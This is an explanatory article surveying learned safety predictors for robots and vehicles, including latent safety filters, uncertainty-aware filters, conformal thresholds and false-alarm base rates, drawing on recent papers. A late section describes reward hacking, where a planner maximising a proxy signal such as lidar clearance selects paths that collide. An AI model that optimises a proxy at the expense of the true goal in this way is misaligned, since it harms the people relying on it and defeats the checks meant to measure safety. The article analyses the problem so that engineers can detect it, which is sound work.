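A car has to compute time-to-collision in software, because ordinary cameras and lidars don't measure it directly. The software must detect road users in the sensor data, track each one from moment to moment, and estimate its speed. Detection now usually relies on learned networks, so the computed time-to-collision is partly the output of a model. If the detector misses a cyclist, the car computes no time-to-collision for that cyclist.

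Time-to-collision depends on the gap and the closing speed, and the closing speed is harder to measure accurately. Suppose a sensor measures the gap to the car ahead ten times a second, with a typical error of 0.1 m. The difference between two successive readings gives the closing speed with a typical error of 1.4 m/s. If the true gap is 20 m and the true closing speed is 2 m/s, time-to-collision is 10 s, but the computed value could easily be 6 s or 33 s. Comparing readings a full second apart reduces the error to 0.14 m/s, but it gives the average closing speed over that second, which is 4 m/s below the current speed if the car ahead has been braking at 8 m/s² throughout.

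Tracking programs use filters that combine the readings with a model of how vehicles move, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Salah and colleagues warn that tracking errors, such as swapping the identities of two road users or losing one behind another, tend to cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first. A perception system can therefore do well on standard detection tests and still lose track of a vehicle when its time-to-collision matters most.

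## How can records of past failures train a predictor of danger?

Contact between two objects has a simple geometric definition, but many harms do not. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, no formula gives how close the bag is to spilling. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. People can therefore label photographs by outcome, and a network trained on them can serve in place of a formula.

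### From a log to a warning

Training starts with a log of episodes that contains the sensor readings and actions for every step. Someone marks the steps at which the failure is present. Engineers then decide how far back from the failure to extend the label, train a classifier to predict the label, and choose the score above which the classifier raises an alarm.

The number of steps labelled before a failure determines how early a classifier can warn of it. Suppose a robot arm takes 15 steps a second and spills a bag of sweets at step 100. If only step 100 is labelled as a failure, the classifier learns to recognise a spill that has already happened. If the 15 steps before it are labelled too, the classifier can learn to warn up to a second ahead. Labelling all 100 steps adds little, because the early images show the arm before it touches the bag, and successful episodes begin with nearly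 identical images. From those images, the classifier can only learn the overall rate of spills.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use a window of this kind to predict from a car's recent camera images whether it will stay on the track for the next k frames. They compare a single network that predicts the answer directly from the images with a design in which a world model predicts the coming frames and a separate classifier judges them. In tests that included simulated racing, pole balancing and small physical race cars, the world model helped on long windows. However, errors in the predicted frames build up, so the classifier receives images unlike those in its training data. Mao and colleagues therefore keep adapting the classifier during operation, without new labels.

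### Passing the failure back through time

An engineer can avoid choosing a window by training a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of failure at any later time. SQRL, an earlier method that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use for comparison, trains its critic towards this target:

risk at this step = 1 if the failure happens now, otherwise γ × risk at the next step

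The constant γ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose a bag in state A slips into state B half the time and otherwise stays safe. B always leads to C, and C always leads to a spill. If γ = 0.9 and every risk except the spill's starts at zero, repeated updates give these values.

| State | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
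| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Spill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each update carries the failure one step further back. A classifier trained only on images of spills never gets beyond the first column.

The critic's output reflects both how likely a spill is and how soon it would happen. At γ = 0.9, a certain spill 20 steps away scores 0.12, about the same as a 12% chance of a spill right now, so a single threshold can't distinguish the two. The estimate also depends on the robot's behavior. If the bag slips from A to B only when the arm jerks, a robot that never jerks faces no risk at A. The reachability value does not depend on the robot's behavior because it assumes the best available action at every step.

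### A filter against spills

Nakamura and colleagues combine reachability with learned labels in a "latent safety filter." It works on the latent state into which a world model compresses camera images. They build the filter in four steps.

1. They train the world model on recorded images and actions, so that it predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
2. They label images as safe or failed and train a small network, ℓ, to give positive values for the latent states of safe images and negative values for those of failed ones. ℓ takes the place of the margin function.
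3. They compute the reachability value V from ℓ by trial and error inside the world model, so this step causes no new failures in the world. In the simplest task, every practice run starts from a recorded image and lasts 25 steps, since longer runs could drift too far from the data.
4. At run time the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If V is above a threshold there, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter substitutes the action of a backup policy trained to keep V as high as possible.

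In the simplest task, a simulated car must steer around a single obstacle, and a conventional program can compute the exact answer. The training data were 2,000 drives with random steering, which the simulator labelled automatically. The learned value was wrong for 2.4% of states, nearly all of them safe states classified as unsafe. Its backup policy kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting points where safety was possible. A version with access to the car's true position and the true margin kept it safe for 246.

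A second simulated task has no convenient distance to measure. A robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones, and it may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one run where the arm hit them too hard, V became negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while ℓ became negative only at step 28, when they had fallen over. Once V is negative, it is too late to prevent the failure, so the filter has to intervene while V is still positive. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for this task.

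They then ran the arm from 50 starting positions with no filter, with their own, and with a filter based on the SQRL critic.

| | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier, so the comparison mostly isolates how each method propagates failure back to earlier states. The arm toppled blocks in 11 runs with the critic at its stricter threshold and in 10 with the latent filter. Safety was therefore about the same, but the arm still did its task only with the latent filter. A threshold between 0.05 and 0.1 might have suited the critic better, but only those two values were tested. The drop from 18 runs with toppled blocks to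 10 is also uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.08 if the runs are independent.

Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories of a real robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles: 1,000 random movements, 150 careful grasps and 150 deliberate spills. They labelled the images by hand. To get a policy that would reliably make mistakes, they trained one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, having secretly sealed the opening so that nothing fell out.

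With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell. This is fairly good evidence that the filter helps (p is about 0.03), although with only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere between 8% and 55%. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did not interfere with good behaviour.

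The filter was trained on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. In one of those trials it started to intervene before the spill, but too late to stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network treats the bags as similar, while the world model has never learned how a stiff bag moves. If so, better labels would not have helped, because spilled M&M's look much like spilled Skittles.

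A gap in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When the car's world model was trained on drives without right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

### Margins that jump

A label of "safe" or "failed" doesn't show how close the failure was. For the toy car driving towards a wall, the value in cell 4 was 4 at speed 1 but only 1 at speed 3. If we replace the margin, which is the cell number, with a classifier that gives +1 before the wall and −1 at the wall, both states get a value of +1 and the difference between them is lost.

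Restricting the value to +1 or −1 makes little difference to a filter that only switches to a backup policy at the last moment, but it disables a barrier filter, which limits how much of its margin a machine may lose in one step. Changing that limit then has no effect. The filter permits every action until one would make the crash unavoidable, and then has to intervene sharply.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found this problem in latent safety filters. Learned margins jump at the edge of the failure set and are nearly flat elsewhere. In a simulated car with a classifier margin, all the actions they sampled had similarly high values, while a smooth margin rated about half of them as less safe. They also prove a bound on the steepness of the value function:

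steepness of V ≤ steepness of ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL) }

L is the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step, and γ is the discount. If L is at most 1, V is never steeper than ℓ. For γ = 0.99 and L = 1.005, V can be about twice as steep. The bound holds only if γL is below 1, so at γ = 0.99 the distance between nearby states can grow by no more than about 1% per step. Toppling blocks probably don't meet this condition, because small differences in tilt grow quickly.

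Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin. The theorem proves only the converse, that a smooth margin makes the value function smooth, so the evidence for their conclusion comes from the simulated car.

The repair adds a penalty for steep slopes when training ℓ, using the same labels as before. The older method trained the value function only on the backup policy's cautious actions, which might never include grasping the bag. Because a barrier filter has to evaluate the working policy's actions, the new method also includes those in the practice runs.

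In tests with a real robot arm handling a bag of sweets, 80% of runs completed the task safely with the new filter, compared with 38% with the older switching filter. Part of the gain came from completing the task more often, because the older filter could prevent a spill but leave the arm unable to lift the bag. In simulation, interventions became 45% smoother.

The labels haven't changed, so the new slope's intermediate values come from how the world model arranges its latent states, and they still don't measure how close a bag is to spilling. Two images may have similar latent states even though one bag is much nearer to spilling. An engineer who wants to use the slope to measure distance from a spill would have to check it against records of near-spills.

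### Learning from one bit

Hand labelling is unnecessary if every failure ends the episode, as a fall does for a walking robot. The log then shows whether each run ended in failure, which is one bit of safety information. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this bit to correct a flaw in contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses records of where robots happened to go to teach them to reach goals. If a robot passes a doorway some time after an action, training treats the doorway as a goal that the action helps to reach.

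The flaw appears when runs end early. Training picks each example goal from the places the robot reached later, favouring those it reached soon. If the robot falls after ten steps, the method picks from those ten and gives them the same total weight as the hundreds of steps that follow a safer action. Li and colleagues calculate the weight that the shorter run should have, which they call its survival mass:

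survival mass = 1 − γ^(steps until failure)

With a discount of 0.99, a run of ten steps has a survival mass of 0.096 and a run of 500 steps has one of 0.993. The older method sets both to 1, so it overrates the ten-step run, which ended in a fall, about tenfold. A robot trained this way may rush to the goal and fall over there. In harder tasks, early training consists mostly of short runs that end in falls, and the robot can get stuck imitating them.

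The method corrects this in two places. Training weights each example in proportion to its survival mass. A small extra network, a kind of safety critic, also learns to predict an action's survival mass, and the policy adds the logarithm of this prediction to the action's score. Each of the network's training labels records whether the robot was still running after a randomly drawn number of steps, 100 on average. Drawing a new number each time avoids having to choose a fixed window.

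The tests covered 12 simulated tasks with wheeled and sliding robots, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Li and colleagues made the ground more slippery and weakened some of the humanoid's joints to cause more falls, and they made the same changes for both methods. These are the average numbers of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent at its goal in three of the tasks.

| Task | Older method | With survival mass |
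|---|---|---|
| Ant, reach a goal | 277 | 684 |
| Humanoid, reach a goal | 22 | 266 |
| Humanoid, large course with pitfalls | 8 | 474 |

Average time at the goal and average survival time increased in all 12 tasks, though the gain in time at the goal was modest in three. In five tasks, the robot reached its goal in a smaller share of episodes but stayed there longer.

In a test with smaller networks, the humanoid survived for an average of 114 steps on the goal task under the older method. Reweighting the training examples raised this to 146, adding only the survival prediction raised it to 397, and making both changes raised it to 413. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the survival prediction, which is made by a network trained on the failure bit.

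A humanoid that survives for 413 of 1,000 steps is still far from safe, and it reached that level by falling repeatedly in a simulator. The method also labels an episode as survived if time runs out before the randomly drawn step, even if the robot is about to fall. It also can't use harms that don't end the episode, such as a scratch on a wall.

### Reading the model's internals for signs of failure

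The failure classifier in every latent safety filter takes a model's internal values as input but learns from labelled outcomes. The collision monitor of Xiong and colleagues applies the same idea to driving. Its inputs are a driving program's internal values for its forecast of how other road users will move and for its own plan. From these it learns to predict the collision loss, which is high when the planned path runs into another road user. Because the loss depends on the planned path, it can be computed for recorded drives in which nobody crashed.

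In the simulator, braking when the monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate by 63% compared with the same program without the braking rule. The reduction was still 59% when the monitor was not explicitly given the positions of other road users, perhaps because the program's internal numbers already encoded most of that information.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members also comes from inside the model, but it ranked dangerous plans less well than the monitor, which, unlike the ensemble, had learned from collision labels.

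The monitor's inputs limit what it can catch. If the driving program overlooks a cyclist, its internal numbers may contain no sign of the cyclist, but a separate range sensor might still detect the cyclist.

### Why most alarms are false

The simulator puts the car into one dangerous situation after another, such as a vehicle approaching from the side. Danger is rare in ordinary operation, so an alarm there is more likely to be false than in the simulator, even if the predictor's error rates are the same.

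If one step in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 steps include 100 dangerous ones. A predictor that raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous steps (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of safe ones (its specificity) would catch 95 of those 100. It would also raise 4,995 false alarms, one for every 20 of the 99,900 safe steps. Of its 5,090 alarms, 95 would be true, or about 1 in 54. On a robot running at 15 steps a second, the predictor would raise an alarm every 1.3 seconds on average.

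Raising the predictor's specificity would increase the share of alarms that are true far more than raising its sensitivity would. Even if the predictor caught all 100 dangerous steps, only 1 alarm in 51 would be true at the same specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms in 100,000 steps | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 1 in 54 |
| 99% | 999 | 1 in 12 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1 in 2 |
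| 99.99% | 10 | 9 in 10 |

Published scores often hide this problem because unsafe states are far more common in test sets than in normal operation. In the steering task of Nakamura and colleagues, 22% of the test states were unsafe. Their filter flagged 98.6% of those and 2.7% of the safe ones, so 91% of its alarms were correct. If only one state in 1,000 were unsafe and the filter flagged states at the same two rates, about 1 alarm in 28 would be correct. The real figure would depend on where the car spends its time. Many of the false alarms probably lie just outside the unsafe set, where extra caution does little harm, and a car that stays well clear of the obstacle would trigger few of them.

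Training can distort a score in the same way. Engineers often give failures and safe moments equal total weight, as Nakamura and colleagues do, because a classifier could otherwise do well by labeling every moment safe. If a classifier trained this way outputs a 95% chance of danger, the odds are 19 to 1 only if half of all moments are dangerous. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, dividing those odds by 999 gives a 1.9% chance of danger, again about 1 in 54.

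The remedy is to calibrate the predictor so that, for example, about 2% of the moments it gives a 2% chance of failure end in failure. After training, Mao and colleagues add a calibration step that works with any of their designs and comes with a statistical guarantee. They also found that over long windows, calibrated probabilities were easier to predict than yes-or-no labels. Engineers have to calibrate on data in which danger is as rare as it will be in use.

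Requiring two alarms in a row should also raise the share of alarms that are true, from 1 in 54 to about 1 in 4 if errors at successive steps were independent. The real gain is smaller because successive camera images are almost identical, so a classifier that misreads one will usually misread the next.

A 1.9% chance of danger justifies stopping if the harm would be more than about 53 times as bad as a needless stop. Stopping is easily justified for a car about to hit a pedestrian, provided the sudden stop doesn't itself cause a crash, but probably not for a robot arm that might drop one sweet. A machine can also respond to a weak alarm by slowing down, which is less disruptive than a full stop and gives the predictor more time to collect evidence.

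## When does a signal from inside the model help?

A predictor trained on past failures works for failures that resemble those in its training data. In Jenga, where players pull blocks out of a wooden tower, the tower can fall in far more ways than anyone will film. Measuring distance doesn't help either, because a leaning tower isn't about to hit anything. A remaining clue may be that the situation is unlike anything in the model's training data, which ensemble disagreement attempts to measure.

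Gaps in the data also harm predictors that have labels, because a latent safety filter learns from futures that a world model predicts. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe location. A filter trained on such predictions learns that the zone is harmless.

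### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Their method, UNISafe, takes the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues and counts high uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Five or ten small networks predict the next latent state from the present one and a proposed action. Each also estimates how random the outcome is. The uncertainty is

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

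Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, so the subtraction removes the spread due to the randomness that the networks predict. If two networks predict positions 0.2 m apart, u is 0.38 when each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, but only 0.02 when each has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, because the gap is then well within the predicted noise.

The filter then replaces the failure classifier's margin ℓ with

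margin = min{ ℓ, κ × (ε − u) }

where ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a scaling constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The reachability calculation carries both back in time, so the backup policy learns to avoid actions that would lead to an unfamiliar state several steps later.

If even the backup action has uncertainty above ε, the robot halts and waits for a person. In a Jenga demonstration, uncertainty stayed below ε when a block had a new colour, and the filter kept working. Larger changes to the scene made the robot halt.

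### Setting the threshold without examples of failure

No one has examples of situations that haven't come up yet, so the threshold ε has to be based on ordinary data. Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction, which picks a threshold that a new ordinary case will rarely exceed.

1. Set aside N recorded runs that the model did not train on.
2. Give each run a score. For block plucking, this is the uncertainty that only 5% of the run's steps exceed.
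3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. Here α is the accepted rate of false alarms.

With 100 runs and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 96th lowest score. If a new run is exchangeable with the other 100, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is therefore 5 in 101, whatever the distribution of the scores. Worn tyres or a new building can make the new run no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

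The guarantee limits only false alarms about whole runs. A run of 100 steps can satisfy it even if five of those steps exceed the threshold and trigger needless interventions. It does not establish what share of unfamiliar situations the threshold catches, or how many of them are dangerous. A stricter rule, under which no step of a familiar run may exceed the threshold, worked worse because noise in the uncertainty estimates pushed the threshold so high that unfamiliar steps passed as familiar.

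A filter's ability to recognise unsafe states depends heavily on its threshold. In one test, Seo and colleagues trained a simulated car's filter on 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. With a threshold 0.3 higher, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

That test favoured the uncertainty penalty, because the region missing from the data was also the dangerous one. In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square and could do so by driving out of the square. The area outside was safe but unfamiliar, so Seo and colleagues used the simulator's record of the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot would need some other way to tell whether an unfamiliar area is safe.

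### Blocks and towers

In the main simulated task, a robot arm with two cameras has to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe runs. Over 1,000 random starts, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter trained only on known failures, and 20% with a filter that also accounted for uncertainty. Unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%, but the filter with uncertainty still had the highest share of safe successes, at 72%, compared with 68% for the filter without it.

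Seo and colleagues also tried a policy that imitates 200 safe demonstrations, and a harder version of the task with blocks of varied size, weight and friction.

| | Failures, no filter | Failures, known failures only | Failures, uncertainty added | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, ordinary blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation policy, ordinary blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
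| Original policy, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation policy, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, the filter trained only on known failures did worse than no filter. Adding an uncertainty signal cut failures by between a half and two-thirds compared with no filter, but it also left many more runs unfinished in three of the four rows.

How the filter measures uncertainty also affects how many runs go unfinished. In the first row's setting, a version that used the ordinary spread of the ensemble's predictions, without subtracting randomness, failed slightly less often (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

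For the hardware test, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 runs of a real arm at a Jenga tower: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. They then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with an older filter trained on known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. The setup favored the older filter, which they had set to intervene at a higher safety value.

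An effect this large is very unlikely to be luck, but replays of failures can't show how often a filter interrupts good play. A filter that froze the arm would have scored 0%. A person steering the arm with UNISafe on could still tilt and pull blocks freely, which is some evidence on this point, though Seo and colleagues don't report how many games were finished. The tower's layout also stayed the same throughout.

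How much it helps to use the model's uncertainty depends on how many failures the training data contain. Seo and colleagues showed this with the simulated car by adding random drives, some of which hit the obstacle, to 1,000 expert drives that stayed out of danger. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

| Random drives added | Known failures only | Uncertainty added |
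|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 500 random drives, failures made up about 7% of the data and uncertainty no longer improved the filter. In this task, uncertainty compensated for missing failure records. A real tower can fail in many more ways than a drive with one round obstacle, so it would probably need far more records before uncertainty stopped helping, and collecting that many may not be possible.

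### Measuring the model's mistakes

Ensemble disagreement can show that a model lacks data, but not that the world has changed. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that drives 50% faster inside a slippery zone that was absent from the training data. Disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the positions and headings mapped, disagreement was not noticeably different inside the zone than outside it.

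Here the situation probably resembled familiar ones from the start. The networks compute their disagreement from the latent state and the action, so if neither contains information about the slippery floor, the floor won't increase the disagreement. Berger and colleagues describe a different problem, in which predictions start from an unfamiliar state and drift back to familiar ones.

What did reveal it was the next camera image. At each step, Cao and Bansal compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that it infers from the new image. The distance between the two is the observed prediction error. It rose sharply as the car entered the slippery zone, and their filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time. (The car is an illustration, and they give no crash rates for it.)

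The filter turns the error into caution in a simple way. It draws a ball around the predicted next latent state, searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value, and decides on the basis of that value. Larger recent errors make the ball larger. For the radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold as the robot runs:

new a = old a + λ × (α − miss)

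The radius is the 1 − a quantile of past errors, and "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers a from 0.20 to 0.16, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Each step without a miss raises a by 0.01. Four such steps cancel one miss, so in the long run about one step in five is a miss.

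Unlike the fixed threshold, this rule doesn't require exchangeability, but its guarantee is loose until many steps have passed. After T steps, the share of misses is within 17/T of 20%, so after 100 steps it could still be 37%. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physical, and with the cap the guarantee requires exchangeability again. With the settings from their hardware test, the combined guarantee is that the share of misses is at most 45% plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 75%. This guarantee is weak, and it covers prediction errors rather than accidents.

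### An arm, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal then compared filters on a simulated arm that has to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. They tested under ordinary conditions and under two kinds of mismatch: a world model whose time step was too long or too short, and camera images that arrived up to four steps late.

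In ordinary conditions, the filter based on observed error had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. Under the mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many tasks unfinished, because its uncertainty repeatedly crossed the threshold and triggered the backup policy, which stalled the arm. The filter based on observed error had the most successes, and far fewer failures than two filters that use neither uncertainty nor observed error. It also left more tasks unfinished than it had in ordinary conditions, partly because the working policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

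Which filter did better depends on how bad a broken vase is compared with an undelivered globe. Cao and Bansal argue that a failure is irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves everything intact. Their point is fair, but it also favours UNISafe.

Oddly, the same signal was too low on the slippery floor and too high here. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's richer images and many contacts make disagreement more likely. If so, a threshold that gives few false alarms on recorded runs may still give many once the filter's interventions take the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover.

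The hardware test used an arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. It replayed 20 failed and 20 successful runs in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 replays in total.

- In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the failed runs.
- When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the observed-error filter still rescued many runs. The other two rescued few.
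- With images ten steps late, or two-thirds of a second, the best of the rival filters rescued half as many runs as the observed-error filter.

Each comparison rests on only 20 failed replays. In the last condition, the "observed" error was large because the camera was late and the filter was comparing its predictions with old images, though more caution was still the right response.

### A signal that arrives afterwards

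Observed prediction error measures how far a prediction is from an observation, so it is neither a plain measurement of the world nor a signal internal to the model.

| | Measured distance | Ensemble disagreement | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | a range sensor | several trained networks | a prediction and the next observation |
| Can it rate an action in advance? | only with a forecast of where the robot will be | yes | no |
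| Does it respond to a change that the inputs don't reveal? | only if the distance changes | no | yes, once predictions fail |
| Does it refer to a harm? | yes, contact | no | no |

Like disagreement, prediction error can be large when nobody is in danger. It matters in Cao and Bansal's filter because a value function based on failure labels determines whether the nearby states are dangerous. The error is also computed in the world model's own latent space, so it excludes anything the model leaves out. The satellite controller whose world model ignored fuel could have burned its whole supply without a large prediction error.

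The main limit is that the error appears only after the model has been wrong. Cao and Bansal acknowledge this when they call their method reactive. The slippery car still had room between the edge of the zone and the obstacle. A car braking for a wall on a wet road may have no room left, because the first large error comes only when the brakes slow the car less than predicted.

A signal based on past contacts has the same weakness. In the simulated homes of Pham and colleagues, a memory of where the robot had got stuck predicted collisions with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.98, but it couldn't warn of the first contact in a new place. The depth camera could, although its AUC on the same benchmark was lower, at 0.76 to 0.83. The camera missed boundaries with no visible surface, which the memory detected after the first blocked step, so the two signals are more useful together.

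### Does disagreement or error detect failures better?

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested both kinds of signal on a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to handle cables in a data centre. The failures to be detected are mostly dropped cables. The researchers trained a world model on successful runs only, then used either its learned spread or its prediction error as an alarm.

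The spread classified 92.0% of test runs correctly and the prediction error 87.9%. With only 16 test runs, seven normal and nine failed, that gap amounts to less than one run, so it is weak evidence against Cao and Bansal. Averaging over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs doesn't add any new failures. Ward and colleagues suggest that a single prediction can be right by luck in a strange situation, while a wide spread is less likely to occur by accident. Their failures also involved unusual movements, which a model can detect. Their cable test included no failure comparable to a slippery floor that looks normal.

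Seven runs are also very few for setting a threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 15%, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the highest of the seven scores. An eighth normal run exceeds that score one time in eight. Ward and colleagues found false alarms in about 12% of normal runs.

One recorded run shows both the appeal and the weakness of such a monitor. The uncertainty was lowest while the robot held no cable and so couldn't drop one. It rose steeply before a drop, while the cable was still in the grippers. It also rose during grasps that the operator broke off, which were harmless but rare in the training data. It returned to normal once the cable had fallen out of view.

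### Why did uncertainty help the arm and not the wheeled robot?

A penalty on uncertainty raised the collision rate in Wang's simulated room, while a limit on uncertainty lowered the failure rate in block plucking. The two experiments differ in at least four ways, any of which could explain the opposite results.

**Weight or limit.** Wang's weighted penalty always favours the more predictable path, as with the robot that had to choose between a familiar wall and an open floor. A limit doesn't penalise uncertainty that falls below it. If the limit is set above the uncertainty of both paths, both are allowed, and the robot can then choose between them by clearance.

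Seo and colleagues provide some direct evidence on when an internal signal helps. They trained a block-plucking policy from recorded data and subtracted 0.5 times their uncertainty measure from the reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs with ordinary blocks and 95% with varied ones. When they added the UNISafe filter to the same policy, failures fell to 26% and 36%, while unfinished runs rose from about zero to 33% and 23%. The penalty did help, since a policy trained without it did nothing meaningful. We can't attribute the drop in failures to the filter's uncertainty limit alone, because the filter also contains a failure classifier.

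**Calibration.** With a conformal threshold ε, uncertainty above ε means the situation is rarer than almost everything in the recorded runs. Wang's penalty had no such reference point. The raw action scores that Pham and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.30 and 0.67, and a high score meant more danger in some navigation programs and less in others.

**Uncertainty with or without a failure signal.** Wang's planner used uncertainty as its only risk term. Seo and colleagues tested a similar setup, training the world model and filter only on successful runs so that every failure counted as unfamiliar. It failed in 28% of runs, about the same as the filter that used only known failures. Combining the two reduced failures to 20%. The difference was larger with varied blocks, where the failure rates were 46% and 49% separately and 22% together.

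**What the ensemble can detect.** In block plucking, the networks work on latent states that come from camera images showing the blocks. Wang's ensemble apparently had no information about obstacles.

None of these experiments varies the four one at a time. A direct test would be easy to run in Wang's simulator. It would keep the lidar term, add a calibrated limit on the uncertainty of an ensemble that predicts lidar readings, and count collisions and goals reached. If the limit made no difference, that would be consistent with the simulated car results, where uncertainty stopped helping once the failure signal covered the hazard well.

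The results also show a problem with Wang's rule, which rejects any signal whose AUC against outcome labels is below 0.65. A detector of unfamiliar situations could fail that test and still be useful, because the log contains none of the cases the detector is meant to catch. An engineer can check such a detector by leaving a known kind of failure out of the training data and counting how often the detector flags it, as Seo and colleagues did with the car's failure region.

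## Can a learned system satisfy the measurement without being safe?

Records of past cases are also a limited test of a safety signal because the actions in them were chosen without it. A planner or policy that uses the signal will choose different actions.

An engineer cares whether the robot hits something, but measures a quantity that usually correlates with that outcome, such as the clearance measured by a lidar. A search that maximises the measurement tends to find cases where the measured clearance is high but the robot still hits something.

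### Choosing the best of fifty paths

Suppose a robot compares 50 paths, as Wang's planner does, and every one clears the nearest obstacle by 0.10 m. The robot measures each clearance with an independent error of typically 0.02 m, the noise of Wang's lidar. Any single reading is right on average, but the planner takes the path with the largest reading. The largest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 times the typical error, so the chosen path appears, on average, to have 0.145 m of clearance when it has 0.10 m. For a planner that compares 2,048 paths, like that of Roth and colleagues, the largest error averages about 3.4 times the typical error.

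Noise of this kind reduces the margin, but where the true clearances differ, the planner still does better on average than a random choice. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one path in ten ends in a collision, and the lidar gives nine-tenths of these paths a smaller clearance than any safe path. The rest, one path in 100 overall, lead through a glass door that the lidar misses, and they get the largest clearance readings. On a log of randomly chosen paths, this signal has an AUC of 0.90, far above the 0.65 that Wang requires, but the planner picks a glass path whenever one is among its candidates.

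| Paths compared | Chance that the chosen path ends in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |

Searching a little makes the robot much safer, but searching too much makes it far more dangerous than not searching. If the robot compares 50 paths, every path on which it collides has a larger sensor reading than any path it drives safely. The sensor's AUC on the paths the robot drives is therefore 0, although the same sensor had an AUC of 0.90 on the log.

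*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by this kind of comparison. A proxy reward must correlate with the true goal under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy. If the base policy picks a path at random, the planner with 50 candidates meets the definition and the one with ten falls just short of it. In the paper's traffic example, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes, but a policy trained to raise average speed did worse on the true goal than typical human driving.

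One step in Wang's checklist would catch the problem. Under this step, engineers keep computing the signal's AUC against real outcomes while the robot is in use, and fall back on a more direct measurement if the AUC drops. However, they can't compute the AUC without data from collisions.

### Robots that scored well and failed

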